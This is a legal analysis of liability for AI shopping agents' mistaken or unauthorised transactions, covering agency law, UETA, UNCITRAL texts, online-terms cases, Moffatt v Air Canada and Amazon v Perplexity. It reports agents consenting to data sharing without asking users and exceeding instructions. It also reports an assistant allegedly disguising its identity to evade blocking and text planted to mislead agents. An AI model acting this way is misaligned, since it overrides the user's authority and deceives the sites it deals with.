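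In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue against applying agency law directly to software. They treat it instead as a list of problems that engineers should solve, including agents that overstep their authority. A human assistant can walk into any shop and ignore instructions, whereas a program usually has to act through an API, an interface for sending requests to another program that accepts only the kinds of requests it was built to accept. If the $80 limit were built into the payment API, the API would reject an $800 order however badly the agent had misread the consumer's instructions.

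Desai and Riedl find that computer science has largely neglected the duty of loyalty and conflicts of interest, which are central to agency law. They also want agents to explain their actions so that users can prevent or reverse mistakes. These measures would reduce the number of disputed orders but do not determine who pays for a mistaken order that gets through.

### Risky agents without intentions

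Much of the law makes liability depend on what somebody intended or knew, but an AI agent has no intentions in the human sense, a fact the other two views play down. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) worry that people could escape liability by having an AI agent act for them. They propose that courts presume the agent intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, and judge the people who design and use it by objective standards such as reasonable care.

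Ayres and Balkin answer the objection that this is unfair to users by asking why liability ever depends on a person's state of mind. In free speech cases, for instance, American courts require proof of what a speaker knew, so that the fear of liability does not silence honest people. A program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear, so they see no reason to extend the same leniency to it.

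For contracts, Ayres and Balkin hold that a user whose AI agent makes a deal on her behalf may not object that she did not know what it was doing. This rules out the weakest defence in variant (a). The consumer's better defence is that the agent disobeyed her, which Ayres and Balkin, who develop their theory mainly through defamation and copyright, do not discuss. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. This suggests that her AI agent should bind her where a human assistant would have, as one with a $1,000 letter would. But the principle gives no reason to treat her worse than the employer of a human assistant, so if the assistant's purchase would not have bound her, it is hard to see why the AI agent's should.

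Under Ayres and Balkin's view, the provider is more likely to be liable than under the others. They would hold designers responsible for carelessness in building, testing and updating AI systems, much as manufacturers are responsible for defective designs, and a warning to users would not excuse an unreasonable design. In the ink purchase, a court could ask whether a careful provider would have compared the number the consumer typed with the number in the order. Ayres and Balkin would also hold users to reasonable care, so a provider might reply that someone who wants to spend $80 should not leave a $1,000 mandate in force.

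### When the three views disagree

In variant (a), the consumer must pay the seller under every view. The results differ if the seller can see something else. In the table, the agent still orders 20 cartridges for $800.

| What the seller could see | Tool | Authority by analogy | Objective standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mandate for up to $1,000 | Consumer bound | Consumer bound | Consumer bound |
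| A mandate for up to $80 | Bound, unless the law of mistake releases her | Not bound | Probably not bound |
| No mandate, only valid payment details | Consumer bound | Bound if handing over the card implied authority for a purchase of this size | Probably bound |

The middle row matters most to anyone designing a mandate. A seller who can read the $80 limit and ships anyway cannot reasonably believe the agent had authority to exceed it, and only a strict version of the tool view would hold the consumer to the order by default. In the last row, a court applying the analogy would have to decide what a person communicates to others by giving a program her card. It seems fair to infer that she authorized ordinary household purchases, but 20 cartridges may be a borderline case.

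### Instructions too vague to count as assent

Many people will give an agent a broad instruction, such as "keep the printer supplied", rather than the precise kind considered so far. Lauren Henry Scholz, a law professor, argued in *Algorithmic Contracts* (2017) that this is a problem for contract law, which depends on whether a party has shown an intention to be bound. If a person uses an algorithm as a simple tool, its output reflects choices the person has made. But when people cannot follow how the algorithm reaches its decisions, a broad objective may specify too little about the resulting deal to count as assent to it. Scholz proposes borrowing from agency law and treating the algorithm as a constructive agent of the business that uses it.

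Under agency law, a vague instruction tends to widen an agent's actual authority. Under the Restatement's test, which Ayres and Balkin also cite, an agent's understanding is reasonable if it fits what the principal communicated and what a reasonable person in the agent's position would infer. A human assistant told to keep the printer supplied could therefore defend buying 20 cartridges for a busy office. On the assent objection, however, the same vagueness makes it less clear that the user agreed to buy 20 of anything.

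The agency answer seems better where the seller has something to rely on. To that seller, a user who hands over a broad task and the means to pay for it appears willing to accept a range of results, though not necessarily every result. Desai and Riedl cite a February 2025 *Washington Post* column whose writer let ChatGPT's agent handle some errands and found that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. A request for cheap eggs would not authorize that price, even though it names no figure, because no reasonable shopper would understand it that way. A court could reach this conclusion by applying the Restatement's test to the instruction, without examining the model.

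The objection is weak in variant (a), where the consumer complains that she gave an exact instruction and the agent did something else.

### Treating the bad bargain as an accident

Another proposal would treat the most unpredictable bargains under tort, the law of wrongs such as negligence, rather than contract law. An order that the user could not have foreseen would create no contract. But a person who releases an unpredictable program into a market would have to compensate sellers who are harmed by acting on its orders, as she would for other accidents. *Machines Without Principals*, an article mainly about driverless cars and drones, suggests more generally that courts may have to decide liability "on a basis other than agency" once machines act with complete autonomy.

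The choice between contract and tort affects how much the consumer owes. Suppose the seller spent $30 on shipping in both directions and $20 on restocking. Under a contract, the consumer owes $800 and keeps 20 cartridges, though she has only one printer. In tort, she would return them and owe at most the $50 that the seller lost by relying on the order.

Sellers would find it harder to recover even the $50. Negligence requires carelessness, and a consumer who types a clear instruction into a widely sold product has not obviously been careless. Courts are also reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial losses unless the parties had a special relationship. A strict liability rule would remove the need to prove carelessness, but legislators or judges would have to create it. And a seller could not know before shipping whether a judge would later find the order unforeseeable,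 so filling any order from an AI agent would carry some risk.

Tort law is better suited to a dispute between the consumer and her provider. The seller gets the price it was promised, and the consumer can try to recover her loss from the company that could have prevented the misreading. Her tort claim would still have to overcome the exclusions in the provider's terms and the rule against recovering purely financial losses, so she may have a stronger claim in contract or under consumer law.

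### Air Canada's chatbot

Businesses also deploy agents, which they usually buy or rent from somebody else. *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known decision on whether the deploying company is responsible for what the software tells a customer. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not grant the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the claim.

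Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

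The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Desai and Riedl describe the chatbot as having promised a price that the airline did not want to offer, which sounds like a contract, but the tribunal did not decide that a chatbot can make a contract its operator never approved. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other courts. The company that built the chatbot was not a party, so the tribunal did not have to divide the loss between deployer and provider.

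*Moffatt* is closest to a version of the ink purchase in which the seller's agent makes the mistake, for example by quoting half the proper price. It suggests that the seller could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent. Desai and Riedl mention an entrepreneur who honoured the wrong prices his AI tools had quoted and kept testing the tools to prevent more errors.

The deploying company is normally the party to the contract because the agent acts in its name and for its business. The provider becomes a party if it buys or sells in its own name. A shopping service that buys the ink from the seller and resells it to the consumer owes the seller the $800, regardless of what she typed. The same is true under agency law when a company acts for a customer without revealing that it has one, because the seller thinks it is dealing with that company and can hold it to the contract.

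No court or tribunal appears to have ruled in 2026 on whether a buyer must pay for a purchase that exceeded an AI agent's instructions. In June, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described responsibility for harm to consumers as a wide open question.

### What regulators expect of businesses

Regulators have moved faster than the courts, though on a different issue. On 9 March 2026, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law in the UK, issued guidance for businesses that use AI agents with their customers. According to *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (CMA, 2026), a business is responsible for what an AI agent does just as it is for what an employee does, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. Breaches of consumer law can lead to fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and orders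 to compensate customers. The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as placing responsibility on the business that deploys the agent rather than on the model's developer. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC points out in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), but it indicates how the CMA will apply binding statutes.

The comparison with employees concerns regulatory duties, such as giving accurate prices and honouring refund rights, and does not make the software an agent in contract law. In a CMA example similar to the ink purchase, a company uses an AI agent to find deals for consumers, and the CMA expects the results to match what each customer asked for. Because the provider of a shopping agent also serves consumers, it could face enforcement action for its own conduct if the agent regularly ordered 20 items when customers asked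 for 2, even while the consumer remained liable to the seller.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission has taken a similar position on companies that deploy agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. The responsibility of toolmakers is more contested there. Two years earlier Andrew Ferguson, now the commission's chair, dissented when it penalised Rytr, which made a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. He objected to punishing the developer of a general-purpose tool for the possibility that other people might use it to deceive.

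British regulators have since turned to agents that work for consumers. The CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority, the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom coordinate their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's *The future of agentic AI* (March 2026) describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI as an agent acting for its user. That description is of the technology and does not change its legal classification. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) notes that the paper did not consider contractual issues, though a single retail assistant could raise concerns for all four regulators.

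On 30 October 2026 the four regulators published a joint statement on "personal AI agents". According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), it covers each regulator's current work and how existing legal and regulatory frameworks apply to such agents. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* adds that the regulators will work with the government as use of the agents grows. On 16 November they sent ministers a letter setting out what they expect of firms that bring personal agents to market (DRCF, 2026). Those expectations apply to the provider. A court would still apply the law of contract and agency to decide a dispute between the consumer and the ink seller over the $800.

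## Is the user bound by terms that only the agent saw?

Suppose a consumer's agent orders ink cartridges from a seller whose checkout page links to terms of sale. One term sends every dispute to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the court, and bars customers from joining class actions. The agent loaded the checkout page and pressed the order button, but the consumer never opened it. She may owe the seller for the cartridges and still argue that she never gave up her right to sue.

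### The test for a human shopper

American courts ask whether the website gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms, and whether the shopper then did something that signalled agreement. The shopper need not have read the terms. The law firm Proskauer describes a spectrum of designs. With "clickwrap", the shopper ticks a box or clicks "I agree", and courts often enforce the terms. With "browsewrap", the terms sit behind a link and the operator treats use of the site as acceptance. Courts enforce these terms less readily. Other designs fall in between, with a line near the button saying that clicking it means agreeing to the linked terms.

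Two federal appeals in 2026 show how much the enforcement of online terms depends on layout. In *Tejon v Zeus Networks*, a video service put the link to its terms in small gray text below two large red subscription buttons, and a divided court refused to enforce the arbitration clause. In *Dahdah v Rocket Mortgage*, the notice was directly below the buttons, with the link in contrasting blue, and the court enforced the clause, though it called the question close.

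If notice of the terms was inadequate, the sale itself usually remains valid and ordinary contract law supplies the missing terms. The consumer would still face a claim for the price, but she could contest it in court.

### Who has to notice

These courts were judging what a person would see on a screen, but software may read the page differently. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen et al., 2025) reports that some agents work through a page's underlying code in the order it was written, with little regard to visual prominence. Such an agent would notice the gray link in *Tejon* as readily as a headline.

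It seems better for courts to keep asking whether the page would have alerted a reasonable human shopper to the terms, so that using an agent neither improves nor worsens the user's position. If courts measured notice by what the software received, almost any text in the page would qualify, including white text on a white background. Requiring that the user personally saw the terms would let people avoid them, including arbitration clauses, by shopping through an agent.

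The British law firm Cripps comes close to this for English law in *Artificial acceptance* (2026). It treats the agent as a tool and concludes that terms the seller has fairly disclosed bind the user even if the user hasn't read them. The firm considers this fair because users control what they delegate, while merchants cannot tell whether a customer is using AI.

The argument about merchants' ignorance weakens once agents identify themselves. A seller that has verified an agent's signature knows that software placed the order and that a human may not have seen the page. It could send the terms to the consumer and wait for her approval before shipping. The consumer may therefore be able to use the signature to contest the terms, even though it also helps the seller prove where the order came from.

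English courts also expect a seller to do more to draw attention to an unusual or harsh term. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, the motorist won because the car park company had not done enough, before the contract was made, to alert him to a term excluding liability for personal injury. Lawyers sometimes suggest printing such terms in red. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be for a program that reads only the text.

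A seller might instead argue that the agent knew the terms and that the law should impute its knowledge to the user. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a principal generally has notice of facts that an agent knows or has reason to know, if those facts are material to the agent's duties. A company therefore cannot claim that it did not know terms its purchasing manager read. But the Restatement does not count programs as agents, so the rule applies to software only by analogy.

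The seller rarely needs the analogy, because the usual test requires notice rather than knowledge. A letter delivered to a person's chosen address can count as notice even if she never opens it, and a court could treat a page delivered to her chosen software the same way.

Imputed knowledge could also leave the user worse off than someone who shops without an agent. Agents often write down their reasoning. In the experiments by Tang and colleagues, two agents recorded that an information-sharing box was already ticked, and left it ticked. A seller that obtained such a log could present it as proof of actual notice, which sellers could almost never get for a person who skimmed the page.

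### The earlier set-up or the later click

Even when a page states its terms clearly, it is still an open question which act counts as the consumer's agreement. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, asks whether the operative acceptance is the user's earlier configuration of the agent or the agent's later click. The answer can decide a dispute over an arbitration clause.

Suppose the consumer gave her agreement at set-up, months ago, when she accepted the provider's terms and signed the $1,000 mandate. She had no particular ink seller in mind and had seen no seller's terms, so the seller's arbitration clause does not apply to her. It would apply if the set-up screen had clearly told her that the agent would accept sellers' terms on her behalf. She did click to accept the provider's own terms, so an arbitration clause in those may well send her claim against the provider to arbitration.

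If instead the agent's click is the agreement, the version of the seller's clause in force on the day of the click applies, as long as the checkout page gave adequate notice.

*Hoover v Cleo AI*, a Pennsylvania decision of May 2026 that Proskauer also discusses, involved three human users of a financial app. All three had seen a 2019 screen that linked to terms without saying what action would count as agreement. After the lawsuit began, two of them clicked "I agree" on an updated screen. The court applied the new arbitration clause to the existing dispute and sent those two to arbitration, but let the third continue in court. Cleo has appealed the ruling on the third. If an agent clicked "I agree" to close a similar pop-up during another task, and a court treated the click as the user's, she could have to arbitrate a dispute she was already litigating.

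Neither the user's set-up of the agent nor the agent's click is quite enough alone to bind her to the terms. The set-up shows that she was willing to buy on some seller's terms, and the click identifies the seller. Together they are enough for terms a shopper would expect from an ordinary store, but the argument is weaker for unexpected ones. In Patel's example, an agent buys a suitable replacement product whose terms turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. Permission to choose a product does not obviously include permission to accept a subscription.

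Courts can also strike out a term as unconscionable, meaning unfairly imposed and unfairly one-sided. Online sellers usually answer that the customer had a chance to read the terms and went ahead. Patel thinks this answer is weaker when the customer was never at the checkout, though courts will probably remain reluctant to void standard terms wholesale. The seller can reasonably reply that the customer chose to be absent and could have told the agent to show her the terms first. As Cripps observes, few people read the terms anyway. The seller's reply seems strong for a routine arbitration clause but weak for the hidden subscription.

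### Statutes that require a chance for human review

Section 20 of South Africa's Electronic Communications and Transactions Act of 2002 contains a protection missing from section 14 of UETA, the American rule on contracts between electronic agents. A party who uses an electronic agent is presumed to be bound by the terms, whether or not they read them. But a party who interacts with an electronic agent is not bound unless a natural person representing that party could have reviewed the terms before the agreement was made.

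Uganda's *Electronic Transactions Act* (2011) contains nearly the same pair of rules, but it provides that the user "shall" be bound instead of presuming it. It also requires that "a person", not necessarily a natural one, could have reviewed the terms. A seller could therefore argue that review by the provider, a company, would be enough if the provider represented the consumer.

The protection makes the most sense for a human dealing with an automated shop. In the ink purchase, the consumer uses an electronic agent to deal with the seller's electronic agent, assuming that no employee reviews the seller's orders. She therefore has the obligation of a user but can also claim the protection. Both statutes make the user's obligation subject to the protection, so the protection should prevail.

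The rule may still do little for her, because the terms only have to be *capable* of being reviewed, and a public link probably meets that requirement even if she was asleep when the agent ordered. The rule matters more when programs exchange terms directly. If the seller's system generated an arbitration clause for this one order and her agent accepted it half a second later, no human had a real opportunity to read it. The rule protects the seller in the same way from conditions that a buyer's agent adds to an order.

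### An agent that agreed to more than it was told

In a study accepted to the 2026 CHI conference on human-computer interaction, Tang and colleagues tested what agents accept while completing a task. They instructed an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to subscribe to a content creator. The page included a confusingly worded question about personalised advertising. The agent treated consent as necessary for the subscription and agreed to share the user's data without asking the user.

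This was one of 16 "dark patterns", designs that manipulate users, that the researchers built into mock shopping, social media and video sites, with one pattern per site. They first tested six agents: four general language models connected to browser-control software, and two commercial agents built to operate computers, OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use. They then recruited 22 people. Each person did eight tasks alone, and for another eight watched recordings of Operator and decided whether to let it continue.

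The table gives the results for three patterns that bear directly on consent. The percentages are the shares of people who avoided the pattern.

| Design | Six agents | People alone | People overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected consent | 4 failed, 2 stopped to ask | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 3 failed, 1 avoided it, 2 stopped to ask | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Pressure to disclose information | 4 failed, 2 stopped to ask | 25.0% | 50.0% |

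In all three rows, only the two commercial agents stopped. Their makers had programmed them to seek confirmation for sensitive steps, which also makes the legal question easier, since a user who confirms has given her own consent.

Oversight raised the avoidance rate in ten of the 16 tasks, left it at 100% in four and lowered it in two. The paper's text reports 14 improvements, which is correct only if the four ties are included. About 11 people did each task in each condition, so a few individuals could change any of these percentages substantially. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the weakness also appears in a different set-up. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2026) introduced 700 web tasks containing dark patterns, 100 of them from real websites, and found the patterns highly effective at steering agents.

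The people working alone also did badly, so an agent's mistaken consent is not obviously less reliable than a tired shopper's. The stronger objection to binding the user is that a company has hardly given conspicuous notice if it words a question to confuse readers, whether a person or an agent clicks.

Consent to data sharing may also have to meet a stricter standard than assent to a contract. EU data protection law requires a specific, informed indication of the person's own wishes, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not provide one. An agent that leaves the box ticked does little more to show what the person wants. Even if the user later proves that they did not consent, they may not be able to recover the data. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares the user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a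 table and moves on to another, while the first restaurant keeps the address.

### Amazon v Perplexity

Users also personally accept some terms that restrict what their agents may do later. Amazon's customers agree to its Conditions of Use, which require AI agents to identify themselves and stay in the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Comet, a browser made by the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that can shop from within a customer's logged-in account.

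Comet sent websites no indication that an agent was using it. Browsers send websites a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request, but the string is unsigned and the software's maker can write anything in it. In a letter of 31 October 2025, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google Chrome and demanded that it stop. Amazon could have used an accurate string to block the assistant, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to send one. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

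Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues. She found strong evidence that Perplexity's Comet entered accounts with the user's permission but without Amazon's, and held that the user's permission was not enough. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) notes that she relied on *Facebook v Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that kept accessing Facebook through its users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop. She also ordered Perplexity to destroy the Amazon data its agents had collected.

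Perplexity appealed the next day. By 17 March the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had put the injunction on hold, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported. The court heard argument on 11 June and set the injunction aside on 4 August.

In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Smith (2026) reasoned for the panel that the statute punishes a person who "accesses" a computer, and that Perplexity's assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon's servers directly. On this evidence, the user was the one accessing Amazon. The panel also worried that Amazon's reading of the statute could make ordinary customers criminally liable as accomplices.

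The panel decided the appeal on access and did not reach authorisation. It therefore neither held that a customer's permission overrides a site's prohibition nor reviewed Judge Chesney's view on that point. Smith limited the ruling to these facts, left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

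Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. According to MLex (2026), it argued that the panel had failed to defer to the trial judge's findings of fact and to apply an earlier Ninth Circuit decision. The court denied the request on 10 September, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), and the case went back to the trial court.

Amazon then turned to a contract argument. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant, which Amazon says also does not identify itself. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that an unauthorised agent's access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

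That notice fits the August ruling fairly well. If the customer is the one accessing the store, she also breaks its conditions when she sends a forbidden agent, and she cannot excuse this by saying that only the agent saw them. She is unlikely to face a damages claim over a few cartridges, but she could lose her account.

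## When can a mistaken or unexpected transaction be undone?

Under the rules on attribution and authority, the consumer who wanted 2 ink cartridges in most cases owes $800 for 20. The law releases people from some bargains they made by mistake, but less often than many expect, because a seller who ships an ordinary-looking order has done nothing wrong. Her chances depend mainly on whether she or her software made the error, and on whether the seller could have noticed it. In variant (c), the stolen key, she has no transaction to undo unless some agreement made the thief's order hers.

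### Section 10 of UETA

Section 10 of UETA, the American statute that treats a program's order as the act of the person who uses it, applies when a change or error occurs in a transmission between the parties to a transaction. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws illustrates both terms in its official comments. If a buyer orders 100 widgets and the buyer's own computer system turns the order into one for 1,000, a change has occurred. If the buyer means 100 but types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing, that is an error. In the ink purchase, variant (a), in which the agent misread 2 as 20, resembles the change, while variant (d), in which she typed 20 herself, resembles the error.

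Paragraph (1) applies when the parties have agreed on a security procedure to detect changes and errors. If one party follows the procedure and the other doesn't, and following it would have exposed the problem, the party who followed it may avoid the effect of the faulty message, whether a human or a machine caused the problem. Suppose the consumer and the seller had agreed that the seller would text her before accepting any order for more than 10 cartridges, and the seller's system skipped the text. She could avoid the order in variants (a), (b) and (d), because her reply would have revealed the mistake.

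UETA's definition of a security procedure includes encryption as well as call-backs, so checking a digital signature can count as one. But a signature check only catches a number altered after signing. If a buyer's agent signs the wrong number, the check won't catch the mistake, because the seller receives exactly what the agent signed.

Paragraph (2) gives individuals a right of their own. Someone who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent may avoid the result if that electronic agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error. The typical beneficiary is a shopper who types 20 instead of 2 on a website that takes the order without showing a summary. The drafters reasoned that two people can usually sort out a slip before either acts on it, whereas a machine may already have shipped the goods. On learning of the error, the shopper must meet three conditions:

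- She promptly tells the seller about the error and says that she did not intend to be bound.
- She takes reasonable steps to return the goods, or to destroy them if the seller prefers, following the seller's reasonable instructions.
- She has not used the goods or received any benefit from them.

The last condition is the strictest. A shopper who has put one of the 20 cartridges in her printer loses the right. So does someone who bought information, because the drafters regarded mere access to it as a benefit that nobody can give back. Sellers can avoid paragraph (2) by adding a confirmation screen, as the drafters intended.

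Paragraph (3) leaves all other changes and errors to other law, including the law of mistake, and to the parties' contract. Under paragraph (4), the parties can agree to vary paragraph (1) but not paragraphs (2) and (3). This ban has limited effect on paragraph (3), because the law of mistake often allows a contract to put the risk of a mistake on one party.

### Can users reverse their own agents' errors?

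Some writers on AI agents interpret paragraph (2) much more generously. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, an article for Stanford University's legal technology centre CodeX, Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They write that section 10(2) lets the agent's customers reverse a transaction if the agent gave them no way to prevent or correct the error, regardless of the provider's terms. The Future of Privacy Forum similarly writes that individuals may avoid transactions their agents entered into if they had no such opportunity, even if the user made the error.

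The text does not support this claim for the mugs or for variant (a), because paragraph (2) covers only errors that the individual made. According to comment 4, an error by the electronic agent is a "system error", which falls under paragraph (1) if the parties agreed on a security procedure and otherwise under the general law of mistake. The Future of Privacy Forum's "even if" should be "only if", because the right does not exist unless the user made the error.

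The individual must also have been dealing with another person's electronic agent, which in a purchase is normally the seller's. The paragraph makes sellers bear the loss when their own websites lack safeguards. On the generous interpretation, a seller with a good confirmation screen would bear the loss because the buyer's software had none, even though the seller cannot inspect or fix that software.

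The claim does work if the provider buys the ink itself and resells it to the consumer, because she is then a buyer dealing with the provider's electronic agent. If she typed 20 by mistake and saw no confirmation, she could avoid the resale. But if the provider only places the order for her, it is not a party to the sale, and cancelling her instruction to the provider does not cancel the agent's order to the seller.

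Variant (d) is a harder case against an ordinary seller because the consumer made the error herself. Her lawyer could argue that she dealt with the seller's system through her agent, much as shoppers deal with a website through a browser. But an agent that chooses the seller and places the order unsupervised does more than a browser does. And if the seller's checkout displayed the quantity before accepting the order, it gave the agent a chance to correct the error, though the agent had no reason to think 20 was wrong. A court would probably refuse her the right.

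The text of section 10 does not keep an agent's purchases open to cancellation until the user has had a chance to review them, though Stern and Greenwood wonder whether it might. Their advice that providers let users check a purchase before it becomes final is still good, because the check catches errors and produces evidence that the user approved. But a user who skips the check because she expects to cancel later may find that the seller can hold her to the order.

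### Input errors, electronic mistakes and unexpected actions

Article 14 of the 2005 UN convention on electronic contracting is the international counterpart of UETA's paragraph (2). It applies when a natural person makes an input error in a message to another party's automated system and gets no opportunity to correct it. That person, or the company the person works for, may withdraw the part of the message that contains the error if they notify the other party as soon as possible and neither the person nor the company has received any material benefit from the goods. The article gives no right to correct the error, for example by changing the quantity from 20 to 2. If the order is for a single product, withdrawing the quantity leaves no order.

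According to UNCITRAL (2025), the typical case is an unintentional keystroke when ordering through a website. Like the American rule, the article therefore applies only when a human made the error and the system belongs to the other party.

The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA) is more relevant to the errors of AI agents. The drafters of UETA completed it in 1999 as a template for US state laws on contracts about software and digital information, but only Virginia and Maryland enacted it. Section 206 allows two electronic agents to form a contract, but a court may grant appropriate relief if their operations resulted from "fraud, electronic mistake, or the like", even if no human made an error. The act does not define an electronic mistake, but an agent ordering 20 items instead of 2 seems a natural example, and text that a stranger planted to mislead an agent resembles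 fraud. Because UCITA covers computer information and not goods such as ink, section 206 could help a Virginian whose agent mistakenly bought 20 software licences but not one whose agent mistakenly bought 20 ink cartridges.

Article 8 of the 2024 model law on automated contracting softens UNCITRAL's principle that users bear the risk of what their systems do. The other party may not rely on a system's action if two conditions are both met:

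- The party to whom the action is attributed could not reasonably have expected it.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

Article 8 covers unexpected results from a system that works as designed, as well as those caused by programming errors, transmission errors or interference by third parties. It therefore covers both the misreading and the planted text. It does not cover a person's typing errors, which UNCITRAL leaves to article 14 of the convention.

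A court would judge the first condition objectively, considering the nature and purpose of the contract, the type of transaction and the parties' past practice. A provider's warning that its agent sometimes gets quantities wrong might count against the consumer, though UNCITRAL accepts that users may not readily understand such information. During the drafting, delegates described an unexpected action as one that the party would have refused, or accepted only on fundamentally different terms, had she known of it. An order for ten times the quantity the consumer wanted seems to fit that description.

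The consumer does not meet the second condition. The seller saw a mandate for $1,000 and an order at a normal price, so nothing suggested that the order would surprise her. If the mandate had contained the $80 limit, the seller should have realised that she did not expect an $800 order, and could not have enforced it. Article 8 can also remove a single term. For example, a seller whose system had recorded that a buyer wanted one delivery might be unable to enforce a subscription term that the buyer's agent had accepted.

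Article 8 is optional even for countries that adopt the model law, because many delegates thought ordinary contract law was sufficient. The parties can also exclude it, so a shopping platform's rules could make every signed order final. UETA does not allow this for errors under paragraph (2).

### Unilateral mistake

Where no statute helps, the consumer has to rely on the general law of mistake. Courts seldom grant relief for a unilateral mistake, meaning one made by only one party. One reason, according to *Making Mistakes with Machines* (Dhanoa, 2021), is that a party who regrets a deal may invent a mistake afterwards.

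English courts and those that follow them mainly consider what the other party knew. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), sellers of hare skins quoted a price per pound when they meant the same price per piece, which made the skins far too cheap. The trade normally priced skins by the piece, and the parties had negotiated on that basis. The court found that the buyer must have realised the offer was a mistake, and refused to enforce it. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com* (2005), a Singapore website listed a laser printer at S$66 instead of S$3,854. Six buyers who knew this was an error ordered more than 1,600 printers, and the court refused to enforce their orders.

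American law makes it somewhat easier for a mistaken party to undo a contract. Dhanoa quotes the test in section 153 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, the contract-law counterpart of the agency Restatement. A party may avoid a contract if she was mistaken about a basic assumption on which she made it, the mistake makes the exchange materially worse for her, and she does not bear the risk of the mistake. The other party must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, unless enforcing the contract would be unconscionable.

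Stern and Greenwood illustrate this test with an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who has a conference in Paris, Texas. The French hotel normally has no reason to suspect a mistake. But if the agent adds a note that the guest is attending a conference in Paris, Texas, the hotel arguably should have known about the mistake.

In variant (a), the consumer assumed her agent was ordering 2 cartridges, and the error cost her $720 more than she meant to spend. It is less clear whether she bears the risk of that error. Under section 154 of the Restatement, a party bears the risk if the agreement assigns it to her, if she went ahead knowing her information was limited, or if the court finds it reasonable to assign it to her. Stern and Greenwood ask whether agents are so well known to disobey instructions that people accept the risk just by using them. A disclaimer in the provider's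 terms doesn't settle that question, because it divides risk between her and the provider, not between her and the seller. The $1,000 mandate is better evidence against her, since she chose a limit more than twelve times what she meant to spend on this purchase.

Even if the consumer does not bear the risk of the mistake, she has to show that enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, because the seller had no reason to know of the mistake. This is much easier to show if she cancels quickly. American courts have often released builders who submitted bids with arithmetic errors and reported them before the customer relied on the bid. If the consumer cancels within minutes, the seller loses only a sale that the consumer never wanted. Once the seller has packed and shipped 20 cartridges at their normal price, it is much harder to call the bargain grossly unfair.

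In variant (b), she would have a further argument if the seller's fault helped cause the mistake. A court might hold the seller partly to blame if the stranger had planted the text in a customer review on the seller's website, and the seller knew of such attacks and left the review up. She could not make this argument if the text was on a page unconnected with the seller.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

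The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading decision on mistakes in contracts between programs. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing offers to trade on it. On 13 April 2017 its staff changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed these offers. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped making new offers, and over the next six days the old ones ran out.

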